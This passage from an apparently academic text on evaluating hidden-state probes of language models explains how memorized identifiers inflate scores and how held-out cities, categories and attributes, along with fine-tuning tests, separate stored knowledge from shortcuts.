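In the identifier task, a classifier using only the identifier's text reached an AUROC of 0.983 for Qwen, well above the 0.944 from the hidden states. The catalogue is fixed, so an invented identifier is wrong every time it appears. Qwen also repeated its invented identifiers, with only 238 distinct ones among its 693 wrong answers. A classifier that memorizes the wrong identifiers in the training set can therefore recognize many of them in the test set. A probe can do the same, because the hidden state at an identifier also encodes which identifier it is.

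Li, Ma and Wang raised the score from 0.944 to 0.978 by turning each identifier into a separate statement that it exists in the catalogue and running a probe on the hidden states for those statements. However, their method has the same problem, since about 94% of the test statements also appeared word for word in the training data.

Li, Ma and Wang could not separate the identifiers completely, because grouping answers that shared a prompt or an identifier put 99.2% of them into a single group. They instead divided the identifiers into five blocks and trained and tested on different blocks, which also changed the labels and hidden states somewhat. The baseline's score fell from 0.989 to 0.809 and the probe's from 0.944 to 0.832, while the gain from adding hidden states rose from 0.002 to 0.029. The two sets of scores aren't strictly comparable, but the drop suggests that both the baseline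 and the probe had relied on identifiers they had already seen. The results also show that memorization can hide or exaggerate the contribution of the hidden states.

The researcher therefore has to choose the test so that remembered labels don't help. Suppose a probe predicts whether cars drive on the left or the right in a given city. It is trained on Leeds and York, where cars drive on the left, and on Lyon and Lille, where they drive on the right. The table compares four things that the probe might have learned.

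| Test city | Correct side | Remembers city names | Reads the country | Reads whether it is on an island | Reads the driving side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leeds | left | correct | correct | correct | correct |
| Bristol | left | guesses | correct | correct | correct |
| Osaka | left | guesses | guesses | correct | correct |
| Reykjavik | right | guesses | guesses | wrong | correct |

Testing a probe on cities left out of its training data, such as Bristol, detects one that has only memorized names. It doesn't detect a probe that decodes "Britain" from the vector and has learned from the labels for Leeds and York that cars in Britain drive on the left. Such a probe gets only the country from the model.

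Holding out categories means leaving whole countries out of training, as with Osaka. Even then, the probe can succeed by using a broader pattern. The British cities and Osaka are on islands and the French cities are not, so "islands drive on the left" fits all of them. Only Reykjavik, which is on an island but drives on the right, breaks this rule, so the held-out categories have to include cases where the likely patterns fail.

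Buckmann and colleagues held out whole American states, which prevents the linear model from learning a state's typical values. They also checked whether it could rank the counties within one state, which would be impossible from the state's identity alone. In most states with at least 50 counties, it beat the written answers on every statistic they could test except population. But the linear model could still rely on patterns that hold across states. If poor rural counties have more overdue mortgages everywhere, it can learn this from other states and apply it to any county whose vector identifies it as poor and rural.

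Holding out attributes is a stricter test, because the probe is trained without labels for the attribute being tested. Separate linear probes for each attribute can't be tested this way, since there would be no trained weights for a new attribute. A bilinear probe can, because it takes a vector for the attribute as well as one for the entity. A researcher could train it on driving sides, currencies and languages, then test it on which electrical sockets a city uses. The probe can't have learned the sockets directly from its labels. It could still rely on related attributes, since many countries that drive on the left also use British sockets, but this would give the wrong answer for Osaka, which drives on the left but doesn't use British sockets.

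Buckmann and colleagues tried something similar, with a method that learns from true values of other statistics and uses the model's own written answers as rough labels for the target statistic. It improved the estimates without any true values for the target, so access to those values can't explain the whole advantage. However, economic statistics are closely related, and the method may have estimated the target from the others.

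No split of the data can rule out every pattern of this kind. It also helps to change the model's knowledge while keeping the probe fixed, as in Gottesman and Geva's fine-tuning test. For the driving example, one could teach the model that people drive on the right in an invented British city. A probe that reads the stored fact should then predict "right", while one that reads the country would still predict "left".
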